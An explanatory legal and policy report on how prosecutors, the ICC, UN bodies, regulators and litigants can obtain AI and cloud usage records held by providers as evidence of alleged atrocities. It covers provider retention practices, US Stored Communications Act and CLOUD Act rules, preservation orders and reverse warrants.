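# Cross-border legal access to AI usage records in investigations of alleged atrocities

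## Who investigates alleged atrocities, and why they want AI usage records

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and armed groups buy cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, often the same products that banks and hospitals use. When such a customer is accused of atrocities, the company may hold evidence of what the customer did, including the files it uploaded, its staff's questions to an AI model, the model's answers, timestamps and bills. In this report, "AI usage records" means all of these records, and "provider" means the company that runs the model or the cloud service.

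Investigators often work in a different country from the one where the records are. A prosecutor in Berlin may want a file that a Seattle company keeps on a server near Dublin. The file may concern an officer in an army with no tie to Germany, Ireland or the United States. No treaty deals with such records by name, so investigators rely on general rules about criminal procedure, data protection and cooperation between states. In *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) observe that states are likewise applying existing international criminal law to digital conduct and do not appear to be writing new rules for it.

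### The core international crimes

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines four crimes. The definitions below condense the court's consolidated text of the treaty (International Criminal Court, 2021).

- Genocide is killing, or one of four other listed acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.
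- A crime against humanity is an act such as murder, torture or persecution that forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, by someone who knows of that attack.
- A war crime is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, for instance deliberately attacking civilians, or launching an attack in the knowledge that the harm to them will be clearly excessive for the military advantage expected.
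- Aggression is the planning or use of armed force by a state in manifest violation of the UN Charter, and only people who control or direct that state's political or military action can commit it.

Much of the difficulty in these cases is proving intent and knowledge. A ruined house can prove that people died there, but not what the officer who chose the house believed about them. The Rome Statute generally requires a person to have acted with both intent and knowledge. Military commanders face a stricter test for their forces' crimes, and can be guilty if they "should have known" of them and failed to take reasonable steps. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. The ICC can try only people, not companies or software, but it can try the people who ran them.

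### Five kinds of investigator

National prosecutors have the first claim on these cases and the most direct powers. They can obtain a production order, a binding order from a court or prosecutor that requires a company within their state's reach to hand over specified data. States normally prosecute crimes committed on their own soil or by their own citizens. Universal jurisdiction also lets a state prosecute core international crimes that foreigners commit abroad against other foreigners. According to Wilmshurst and colleagues, about 106 states provide for it in some form for at least one international crime. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to try or extradite people suspected of the gravest war crimes, known as grave breaches, wherever the crime took place.

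The power is more limited than that number suggests, and the limits vary by country. The British statute on ICC crimes restricts it to UK residents and service personnel, though this limit doesn't apply to grave breaches. Swedish prosecutors need government approval before they indict anyone for an international crime committed abroad. Argentina's constitution allows universal jurisdiction with no link to the country, but recent guidelines for prosecutors call for one, such as a victim who lives there.

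Even so, the caseload is growing. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), the yearly survey by a Geneva organisation that works on such prosecutions, covers 86 cases in 20 countries under universal and other extraterritorial jurisdiction. It records 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025. The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026) reports that Dutch and French courts convicted people of crimes against the Ezidi (Yazidi) minority, Belgian prosecutors filed an indictment over Liberia, and Finland convicted a Russian national of war crimes committed in Ukraine in 2014. TRIAL International adds that many conflicts in which mass crimes continue hardly appear in this caseload.

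The ICC can try crimes committed in a member state or by a member state's national, and the UN Security Council can refer other situations to it. It can take a case only if no state with jurisdiction is genuinely dealing with it. The court's Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) cannot subpoena a company or search its premises, so it has to ask a state to use that state's powers or ask the company to help voluntarily. The office has made digital conduct a priority, and on 3 December 2025 it issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) considers the policy the first major response by an international prosecuting authority to what new technology means for its work.

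UN fact-finding bodies can investigate alleged atrocities but cannot punish them. The UN Human Rights Council sets up commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions for particular countries, and separate mechanisms, such as those for Syria and Myanmar, build case files that courts elsewhere can use. These bodies write letters, interview witnesses and publish findings. They cannot compel a private company to answer, so a provider that ignores their letters ordinarily breaks no law.

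Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a national data protection regulator can order a company to supply any information the regulator needs for its work, and can inspect premises and equipment. But it investigates whether somebody handled personal data lawfully, not who ordered a killing. Professional secrecy also binds its staff, so a regulator could read a record that no prosecutor ever sees.

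Civil litigants are victims, relatives or organisations who sue. They get documents through the court hearing the claim, which can order a party, and in some countries someone outside the case, to disclose them. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal judiciary, says non-citizens can bring certain claims over foreign atrocities in US courts after trying the courts where the crimes took place. It also lists Germany, China and Venezuela among the countries that let courts hear a civil claim alongside a universal jurisdiction prosecution.

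An investigator with weak powers can sometimes get evidence from one with strong powers. Since 2022, for example, EU law has allowed Eurojust, the agency through which European prosecutors coordinate cases, to make evidence directly available to the ICC.

### An invented example

Suppose a military intelligence unit intercepts phone calls in a town it has surrounded. It uploads the recordings to a rented AI model hosted on the provider's computers, not the army's. The model transcribes and translates the calls, then ranks the speakers by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers choose targets for air strikes from the top of the list. One strike kills a schoolteacher and six relatives. The army says the teacher was a fighter. The provider's parent company is American, its Irish subsidiary signed the contract, and the recordings are stored in a data centre in the Netherlands.

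Witnesses and wreckage can establish who died. The provider's records might help with who knew what, when, and on what instructions.

| Record | Kind of record | What it could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's standing instructions to the model | Content data | The criteria for ranking people, and whether they separated fighters from civilians |
| The teacher's transcripts and his place in the ranking | Content data | What the officers could have read about him before the strike |
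| Account names and log-in times | Non-content data | Which account opened his file, and at what hour |
| Hours of audio processed per day | Non-content data | Whether the unit was following a few suspects or a whole town |
| An email asking the provider for more capacity | Provider business record | Who in the army asked, and the reason they gave |
| A support request about mistaken identities | Provider business record, perhaps with content pasted in | When the unit, and the provider's staff, learned of errors |

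Each of these records bears on a different part of a charge. If an officer opened a transcript an hour before the strike and it mentioned five children in the house, that is evidence about whether the officer knew the civilian harm would be excessive. A standing instruction to rank every adult man in the town, fighter or not, could support a broader accusation of crimes against humanity. It would help a prosecutor argue that the unit was attacking a civilian population as a matter of policy, which is part of the Rome Statute's definition of those crimes.

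Even if the support request shows that the commander knew the model kept confusing people with similar names and let the strikes continue, the commander is liable under the doctrine of command responsibility only if subordinates committed a crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues point out that subordinates who cannot anticipate the effects of a digital tool lack the necessary intent, so their superior is not responsible under this doctrine either. A record proving that the model was unreliable could therefore help the defence, unless other evidence shows that the officers knew it was unreliable.

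Provider staff also risk prosecution themselves. The Rome Statute punishes anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, a demanding test that an engineer fixing a customer's software will seldom meet. A separate rule covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime knowing what the group intends, and an email about the purpose of the ranking would matter much more under that rule. *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*, a shorter article by the Chatham House researchers in Just Security, advises companies that sell cloud storage or AI tools to armed forces to check for the risk of complicity. The provider may thus be both a source of evidence and a subject of the same investigation, which gives it its own reasons to resist or cooperate.

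The records may also clear people. Logs could show that an officer rejected the ranking and relied on other intelligence, and the Rome Statute requires the ICC prosecutor to look for exonerating facts as diligently as for incriminating ones. But the logs may not show which officer used the system if several shared one account, and the provider would have no record of an order to fire given by radio.

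Access to digital evidence was mostly not a problem in earlier cases, because the suspects or their associates had published it or police found it on a seized phone. In 2019 a Dutch court convicted a man who had shared on Facebook a picture of himself beside a dead man hanging on a cross. The ICC's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli drew on social media posts showing executions. In the invented example, nobody publishes the prompts, and the investigator may not know that the account exists.

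### Content, non-content and business records

Content data is what the customer put in or got out, including prompts, outputs, uploaded files and stored recordings. Non-content data, such as account details, times, volumes, network addresses and the name of the model, describes use without revealing its substance. Most legal systems protect content more strictly. US law restricts which customer content American providers may disclose to foreign governments, while some of these providers voluntarily hand over non-content data after their own review.

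The EU's e-Evidence Regulation divides the material more finely. It separates subscriber data (who the customer is and what service they bought) from traffic data (when, for how long, from where), and counts everything else in digital form as content. According to the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, a public prosecutor can order the least intrusive kinds, but content requires a judge or court.

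The line between content and non-content data can be unclear for AI services. A log entry with only the time and length of a request is plainly non-content data. But if a unit named its audio files after the people it was listening to, and the log keeps file names, the log contains some of the content.

Provider business records are documents a company makes for its own use, such as contracts, invoices, capacity requests and staff emails. They can survive after a customer has deleted everything in its account, but an investigator may need a different legal tool to get them. The e-Evidence Regulation covers only data about services that a provider offers in the EU, which probably excludes a sales manager's private note about what the army was planning. An ordinary search warrant or a disclosure order in a civil case could still cover that note.

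### Four questions that decide access

The records may not exist. The provider may never have stored the prompts, or may have deleted them on a schedule. If the unit had downloaded a model and run it on its own machines, no provider would have prompts to disclose. A preservation order can stop further deletion while lawyers argue about disclosure, but it cannot recover prompts that have already been deleted.

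If only the army holds the encryption key, an investigator cannot play the recordings, even if the provider hands over all of them. The investigator could probably still read the invoices and log-in times.

Jurisdiction over a crime does not by itself give a court power over the company that holds the records. A German court may be entitled to try the officer who approved the strike but have no means of making an American parent company produce its files. The places where the company is incorporated and where it stores the data both matter, and in the example they lead to different courts. A US court can order the American parent to produce data under its control, even from servers abroad. Dutch authorities can act against a data centre in the Netherlands. Irish courts can issue orders to the subsidiary that signed the contract, and a European production order applies "regardless of the location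 of the data" once the provider and the service fall within the regulation. Servers in the Netherlands do not by themselves bring the crime before the ICC, even though the court sits there. The OTP's policy, as Wilmshurst and colleagues report, rejects the mere transit of data through a member state as a basis for jurisdiction.

Even when an authority has full power over a company, another law may forbid the company to disclose the records. For example, the Irish subsidiary could receive a valid order for the recordings while the army's home state classifies them as military secrets and makes releasing them a crime. The provider would then have to break one country's law or persuade a court to change the order.

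## What AI and cloud providers record, how long they keep it and who can read it

Whether an AI company still has a customer's prompts depends mostly on the product, the contract and the date. The most common retention limit for business customers' prompts is 30 days, and some of these customers can arrange for the provider to store none. Companies generally keep account and billing records longer.

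### One request, record by record

Suppose an analyst in the invented intelligence unit asks a hosted model whether the schoolteacher's transcript suggests that he belongs to the armed group. The analyst's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that programs use to exchange requests and answers. The software must first supply credentials, usually a secret key or a cloud login. The provider can then link the request to an account and to the network address it came from, which is the gateway's address if the traffic leaves through a ministry's gateway.

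The provider's system splits the prompt into tokens, which are fragments of words and the usual unit of billing. It runs the model version the customer chose, counts the tokens in the answer and adds the cost to the bill. Automated classifiers may also score the prompt or the answer for signs of misuse.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes sample entries from CloudTrail, a log that AWS turns on for every account. One entry records the user name, access key, time to the second, network address, calling software and model, but not the prompt or the answer. When a model streams its answer piece by piece, CloudTrail adds a second entry with token counts. In AWS's example, 18,694 tokens went in and 356 came out. A reader might infer from those counts that somebody gave the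 model a long document and got back a short summary or verdict, but could not tell what the document was about. AWS warns that counting both entries as requests overstates the customer's use.

OpenAI separates customer content from "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Approved customers can choose to store their content in a particular region, such as Europe or the United Arab Emirates. This choice does not cover system data, so a customer's prompts and support requests may be stored in different countries. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company keeps its safety classifiers' scores for up to seven years if it flags a chat as violating its usage policy.

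| Record | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in identity or key | The provider; Bedrock customers also see it in CloudTrail | AWS shows recent events by default; a customer can archive them for longer |
| Network address | As above | As above |
| Prompt | The provider, if its rules call for storage; the customer, if it switches on its own logging | Often up to 30 days at the provider |
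| Output | As for the prompt | As for the prompt |
| Token count | The provider, as usage data | OpenAI gives no period for usage statistics |
| Model version | The provider; Bedrock customers also see it in CloudTrail | As for the sign-in identity |
| Safety-filter result | The provider | OpenAI: normally up to 30 days, in its monitoring logs; Anthropic: scores for up to 7 years if it flags the chat |
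| Billing entry | The provider | OpenAI gives no period; tax law usually requires several years |

### How long prompts and outputs last

Providers store prompts mainly to detect abuse, and some store every prompt while others store only suspicious ones. The defaults below apply to business customers in late 2026. The Amazon figures come from AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and the Google figures from Google Cloud. Microsoft describes how it stores prompts on its Azure cloud but doesn't say for how many days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee, Singh (2025), told a customer that the limit was 30 days.

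| Service | What the provider keeps by default | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and outputs from most functions | Up to 30 days; saved conversations and files until the customer deletes them (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged (Anthropic) |
| Microsoft Azure | A sample of prompts and outputs, if automated checks find signs of abuse | Up to 30 days, according to Singh |
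| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable models | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days (AWS) |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days (AWS) |
| Amazon Bedrock, models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Not applicable (AWS) |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days (Google Cloud) |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days (Google Cloud) |

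A single operation can fall under several of these rules. OpenAI's audio transcription and translation functions store no content, even by default. If the unit used them on its intercepted calls, OpenAI would have no copy of the recordings or the transcripts. If the unit then sent the transcripts to a chat model for ranking, OpenAI would normally keep them in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

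Anthropic's documents on retention are hard to reconcile. Its help page gives the 30-day limit in the table. *API and data retention*, written for developers, states that the company does not retain conversation content by default except for its most capable models. For some sessions on users' own machines, the same page gives a default of six years for transcripts, which organisations can retrieve through a compliance service. An investigator would do better to ask which product the customer used than to assume one period for the whole company.

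The company that developed a model may not hold the prompts. Anthropic handles the data when a customer buys Claude directly, but AWS handles it when the customer buys Claude through Bedrock, so a demand sent to Anthropic could produce nothing. Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to prompts sent to OpenAI models on Azure. These rules also change quickly. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* said customers had to allow sharing with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS now states that it does not share customers' content with model developers. The position on Google Cloud is unclear, because Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic states that retained data stays in Google's environment. A demand would have to go to both companies, and it should cite the terms in force on the day of the request.

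Few employees can read stored prompts. Microsoft lets authorised staff see prompts only if its monitoring system has flagged them or they form part of a suspicious pattern. For services in the European Economic Area, those staff work there. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log of every time one of them opens a conversation. Such a log could itself be evidence. If it showed that a reviewer read the unit's ranking instructions in April, the company would struggle to argue that nobody on its staff knew of them in May.

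### Arrangements that leave the provider with little

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the prompt or the output after returning the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this to business customers they approve, with exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. The arrangement does not cover functions that need storage, such as file uploads, but Anthropic does not block customers from using them. An analyst in a unit with a zero-retention contract could therefore leave a folder of intercepted calls on Anthropic's servers by uploading it.

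Some non-content data also survives. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements. OpenAI keeps an administrative log that, according to its *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, records changes to users, projects and access keys. This log could show when the army opened a project for a new unit and which users it added.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to zero retention. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, unless it grants an exception. It argues that some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, becomes visible only across many requests. Some large Bedrock customers are exempt until 31 December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing a system in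 August that looks for patterns across requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The prompts stay on the customer's own infrastructure or in encrypted storage at OpenAI. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. An investigator could ask for that notice even if no prompts exist.

Customers exempt from abuse monitoring can still leave records with the provider. OpenAI's exemption keeps most content out of the monitoring logs but doesn't stop other storage, such as the Responses API's storage of responses for at least 30 days unless the customer opts out. On Azure, approved customers' prompts still go through automated checks, but Microsoft does not store them for human review. An investigator could at least confirm that this storage was off from the customer's account settings, which would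 show "ContentLogging" as "false". By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from its 90-day logging. A defence ministry is more likely to have such an agreement than a small business.

Some logs are stored on the provider's machines, but the customer decides whether they exist and can normally delete them. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a Bedrock log of full prompts, full answers and the identity behind each request. It is off by default, and AWS delivers it only to storage in the customer's own account. Customers can label each request, for example with a team name, which might tie a prompt to one unit. The log misses requests that go through one of Bedrock's two main access points, so a gap in it does not prove that nobody used the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*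 describes a similar log, also off by default.

Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored data, but they normally control the keys. A customer that controls its own key can revoke or destroy it, leaving the provider unable to read the data. However, the provider's systems may still be able to use a key that the customer manages inside the provider's key service, while a key on the customer's premises may be out of their reach. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys in its new storage system. Google does not use customers' keys to encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs, so holding a key would not stop Google from reading a flagged prompt. Even when a customer's key prevents the provider from reading stored files, the provider can usually still see their size and when they were accessed.

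Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it. Special hardware encrypts the memory of a rented machine and produces a signed record of the software running there, which the customer can check before sending anything. If the system works as designed, the provider's administrators cannot read the prompts. The provider still knows which machines the customer rented and for how long.

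Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell governments cloud systems that run apart from the public internet, some of them for classified work. Depending on the contract, the customer, a local contractor or the provider's security-cleared staff may operate the machines. The logs stay inside the closed system, and secrecy law may forbid the provider's staff to describe them. The provider would normally have some records outside the system, including the contract, delivery records, orders for more capacity and emails about faults.

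An army can avoid hosted models by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and running it on its own machines. The developer then has at most a record of the download, and hardware suppliers have invoices. If the army rents the machines instead, the cloud company has rental records. Microsoft, for instance, offers dedicated virtual machines for running models, with the customer managing the infrastructure.

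Providers keep invoices and capacity data under nearly all of these arrangements, partly because tax law requires them to, generally for six years in Ireland and seven in the Netherlands. A sudden jump in rented processors during the first week of a bombing campaign could support a witness's account of automated targeting, but it could equally reflect a new translation tool for office staff. In its 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft relied on such business records and did not look at customer content.

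### When routine deletion destroys evidence

A provider that deletes logs on schedule is usually keeping a promise to its customers, and data protection law often requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. But if the analyst asked about the teacher on 28 February, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days would delete the record of that request by the end of March. By then, a foreign prosecutor may not yet know that the unit used an AI model.

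Safety flags make how long records last somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic may keep a prompt for two years if its classifiers flag it, but it deletes an ordinary request to sort a list of names within 30 days, even though the list may matter more to a prosecutor.

A provider can also redesign its systems so that it has less to hand over. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, which Pfefferkorn wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes how US police came to rely heavily on warrants requiring Google to identify users who had been in a given area. These grew to over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply with these warrants.

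US investigators have also sought AI prompts. Pfefferkorn describes one warrant that the FBI used to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, the chatbot's maker, and another in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify the user behind a particular prompt. If OpenAI can search its stored conversations for a prompt, an investigator with a leaked prompt but no account name might be able to find the account, as long as OpenAI has not deleted the conversation.

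Courts can order providers to stop deleting records, and the best-known such order for AI logs came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the paper's articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. Zerotech Blog's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, dates the order to 13 May 2025. The order covered conversations that users had deleted or marked as temporary.

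OpenAI appealed the order and called it an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Law360 reports that District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June despite the company's privacy objections.

That month, OpenAI told customers that the order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention. An army is more likely to have an enterprise or zero-retention contract than a free account, so an order with the same exemptions might not preserve any of the army's prompts.

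OpenAI's duty to save new logs lasted about four and a half months. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September, under an agreement between the news publishers and OpenAI that reached the court's docket on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the company also had to keep data from any ChatGPT accounts the Times had flagged.

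The publishers needed an order separate from the preservation order to read the logs. On 7 November 2025 Wang told OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs stripped of identifying details. On 2 December she refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. She thought that removing those details and having a protective order, which limits who may see the material and for what purpose, were enough to protect users' privacy. On 9 March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

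The publishers did not need users' names because their claim concerned what ChatGPT wrote. A war crimes prosecutor would usually need to know which account sent the prompt, which would require an order for records with the identifying details left in. The prosecutor also could not use the publishers' copy, because a protective order ordinarily limits the use of such material to the lawsuit in which it was produced.

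## United States warrants and the CLOUD Act

Many of the largest AI and cloud providers are American, so the US Stored Communications Act of 1986 often determines who can read an army's prompts. The Act bars providers from disclosing the content of customers' communications except in listed cases (18 U.S.C. 2702), and it lets US authorities compel disclosure (18 U.S.C. 2703). The CLOUD Act of 2018 amended it to cover data that providers store abroad.

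### What providers may and may not disclose

The ban prohibits providers from disclosing content to "any person or entity", which includes foreign prosecutors, the ICC and UN investigators. In their guide to the CLOUD Act for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Swire and Daskal call the ban a "blocking statute". It applies even when a foreign court has ordered disclosure, and even when foreign police are investigating a local crime by one of their own citizens. A provider that hands over content anyway risks a civil lawsuit. Foreign governments can avoid the ban if they have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, but few do.

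Consent is one of the listed exceptions, so an army that wanted to clear its name could authorise the provider to give its prompts to the ICC. The Act also allows disclosure if the addressee of a message consents, and the provider is the addressee of a support request. In the invented example, the provider could therefore probably disclose the army's email about mistaken identities without asking the army, at least under this Act.

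The rule for non-content data is much looser. The Act bars providers from voluntarily disclosing it to a "governmental entity", but defines that term as a US federal or state body. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) explains that the ban does not stop a provider from giving such data to private parties or foreign governments. A provider could answer a letter from a German prosecutor or a UN commission with account names, log-in times and the volume of audio processed. The Act doesn't require the provider to answer, and European data protection law or the provider's contract with the customer may forbid it.

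As a result, an FBI agent needs legal process to get log-in times that the provider may give a foreign government on request. Congress probably wrote the law this way because it was trying to restrain American police and gave little thought to foreign ones.

### How US authorities compel disclosure

US authorities must meet a higher legal standard to get more revealing records. The table combines the statute's rules with Swire and Daskal's description of Justice Department practice.

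| Instrument | What the authorities must show | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, often without a judge | That the records are relevant to an investigation | Basic subscriber data, such as name, address, log-in times, network addresses and means of payment |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts suggesting that the data is "relevant and material" to a criminal investigation | Other non-content data about the account, such as models used and token counts |
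| Search warrant from a judge | Probable cause that someone committed a particular crime and that the account holds evidence of it | Content, including prompts, outputs and uploaded files |

The text of the Act itself requires a warrant only for the content of communications that have been in a communication service's storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content that a customer sends to a computing service for processing, authorities can use a subpoena or a court order if they notify the customer. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, requires a warrant for emails that a provider holds. The Justice Department then adopted a policy of seeking warrants for all such content. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, want Congress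 to replace the old exceptions with a single warrant rule.

Foreign officers depend on that policy more than Americans do. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. An officer abroad with no US ties may therefore be unable to challenge a search of his prompts on constitutional grounds, particularly if the provider stores them outside the United States.

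Before they have grounds for a warrant, US investigators can also stop a provider from deleting records. Under section 2703(f), a written request obliges the provider to preserve what it has for 90 days, and a second request adds another 90. Civil liberties lawyers object to this power because no judge approves the request and the authorities need not show any suspicion. *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* (Dincer and Mulvey, 2019) calls it an unconstitutional loophole. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022).

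Such a request would be useful for AI logs because providers delete them quickly. A request on 20 March would save the analyst's question of 28 February about the schoolteacher, even if the provider deletes logs after 30 days. It would not require the provider to keep prompts the analyst sends later. Only US authorities can make such a request under the Act, so a foreign investigator must persuade them to make one.

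Providers may normally tell a customer about a warrant, and business contracts often promise that they will, but a court can forbid this with a non-disclosure order. Section 2705(b) allows such an order if the court finds reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, seriously harm the investigation, unduly delay a trial, or lead a suspect to flee, destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses. After Microsoft sued over what it saw as excessive use of these orders, the Justice Department issued guidance in October 2017. Swire and Daskal report that the guidance calls for a clear factual basis and normally limits an order to one year. Atrocity investigations often take much longer, so prosecutors would need to renew the order or accept that the army will learn of the demand.

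### Whether the Act covers AI companies

The Act applies to two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive communications, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers storage or processing on its computers to the public. Congress wrote these definitions decades before today's AI chat services appeared, and courts are still working out how they apply.

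If an AI company fits neither definition, the Act's ban on disclosing content does not apply to it. The company could give prompts to a foreign prosecutor unless a contract or another law prevented it. Coverage by the Act therefore protects customers' privacy but makes foreign investigations harder.

One argument for coverage draws on the Act's history. Pell and Salgado, quoted in Pfefferkorn's lecture slides *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (2026), write that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly and knew that users would upload data for their own purposes, either to store it or to have a computer process it. Information can therefore be a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". On this view, a prompt is content under the Act even though no human receives it.

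Elsewhere Pfefferkorn points out that US courts have treated website visits as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although a computer receives and answers each request. Courts have also counted search queries and entries in online forms as contents. She argues that the model's answers qualify too, because they convey the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel agreed many AI chatbots are probably both kinds of service.

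Whether the Act covers a service may depend on the service's design and contract terms. The ban protects content at a remote computing service only if the provider has no authority to access it for anything other than storage and processing. If an AI company trains its models on customers' prompts, those prompts might be unprotected. In July 2024 a California appeal court accepted a similar argument about social media companies that use their users' content for business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling overturns decades of settled understanding. The ruling does not bind federal judges, and AI companies usually promise business customers not to train on their data.

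The Act's ban applies only to services offered "to the public", and a court might decide that a company's closed cloud for one defence ministry is not such a service. The ban would then not bind the provider, though its contract and the ministry's secrecy laws probably still would.

The known warrants suggest that federal investigators think the Act applies. In the first to become public, unsealed in Maine in 2025, a Homeland Security Investigations agent wanted to identify the ChatGPT user who had written two prompts. The agent suspected that this user ran websites carrying child sexual abuse material. Pfefferkorn points out that the agent's affidavit cites the Act's provisions on both kinds of service without choosing between them. She concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

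The FBI's warrant to xAI arose from a stalking case. Agents searched the suspect's home, learned from him that he used AI, and found visits to Grok in his laptop's browsing history. They then obtained his prompts from xAI. The warrant to xAI is still sealed, so the public cannot tell whether it relied on the CLOUD Act.

In a third case, *United States v. Kim*, a defendant accused of securities fraud asked a federal judge in Manhattan to cancel a warrant to OpenAI, arguing that his ChatGPT records would reveal his defence strategy. The judge refused in June 2026 but left him free to claim legal privilege over particular items later (Suarez and Mieczkowski, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026).

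The companies' policies differ. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gives US authorities non-content data, and Pfefferkorn reports that it requires a warrant or equivalent for content. She finds xAI's policy less clear because it asks for "appropriate legal process" and lists a subpoena among the examples.

### Searching for an account by its prompt

An investigator trying to trace a leaked prompt to an account would need what US lawyers call a reverse warrant, which requires a company to identify the users who match a clue. The Maine warrant came close to one, but its request was narrow. The agent already had evidence about the suspect and quoted two distinctive prompts and several pages of ChatGPT's answers, so a second account was very unlikely to match.

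Broader requests raise constitutional objections, and the closest guidance comes from a bank robbery case. In 2019, police in Virginia obtained a warrant requiring Google to search for phones within 150 metres of a credit union around the time it was robbed. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google disclosed those three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

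In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government had argued that he gave up his privacy by letting Google collect it. The majority rejected this and compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), updated in September, still lists that question as unresolved.

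*Chatrie* concerned location data, so it does not settle whether police need a warrant for prompts. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether they would now need one for Google search histories. He predicted that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance". Suarez and Mieczkowski think that *Chatrie*'s reasoning extends to chat logs but that *Warshak*, the email case, is the stronger authority. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that prompts are no different in principle from search queries, but acknowledges that Colorado's supreme court considers search queries private and Pennsylvania's does not.

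Even with a warrant, a search for every user who entered a particular prompt may be too broad. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court held that warrants to identify all phones in an area are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits because they let officers search without a particular target. A request for everyone who asked a model "is this man a fighter?" would have the same problem and would probably identify many innocent users. It would be much easier to defend a request for whoever submitted a leaked three-page instruction on ranking residents of one town.

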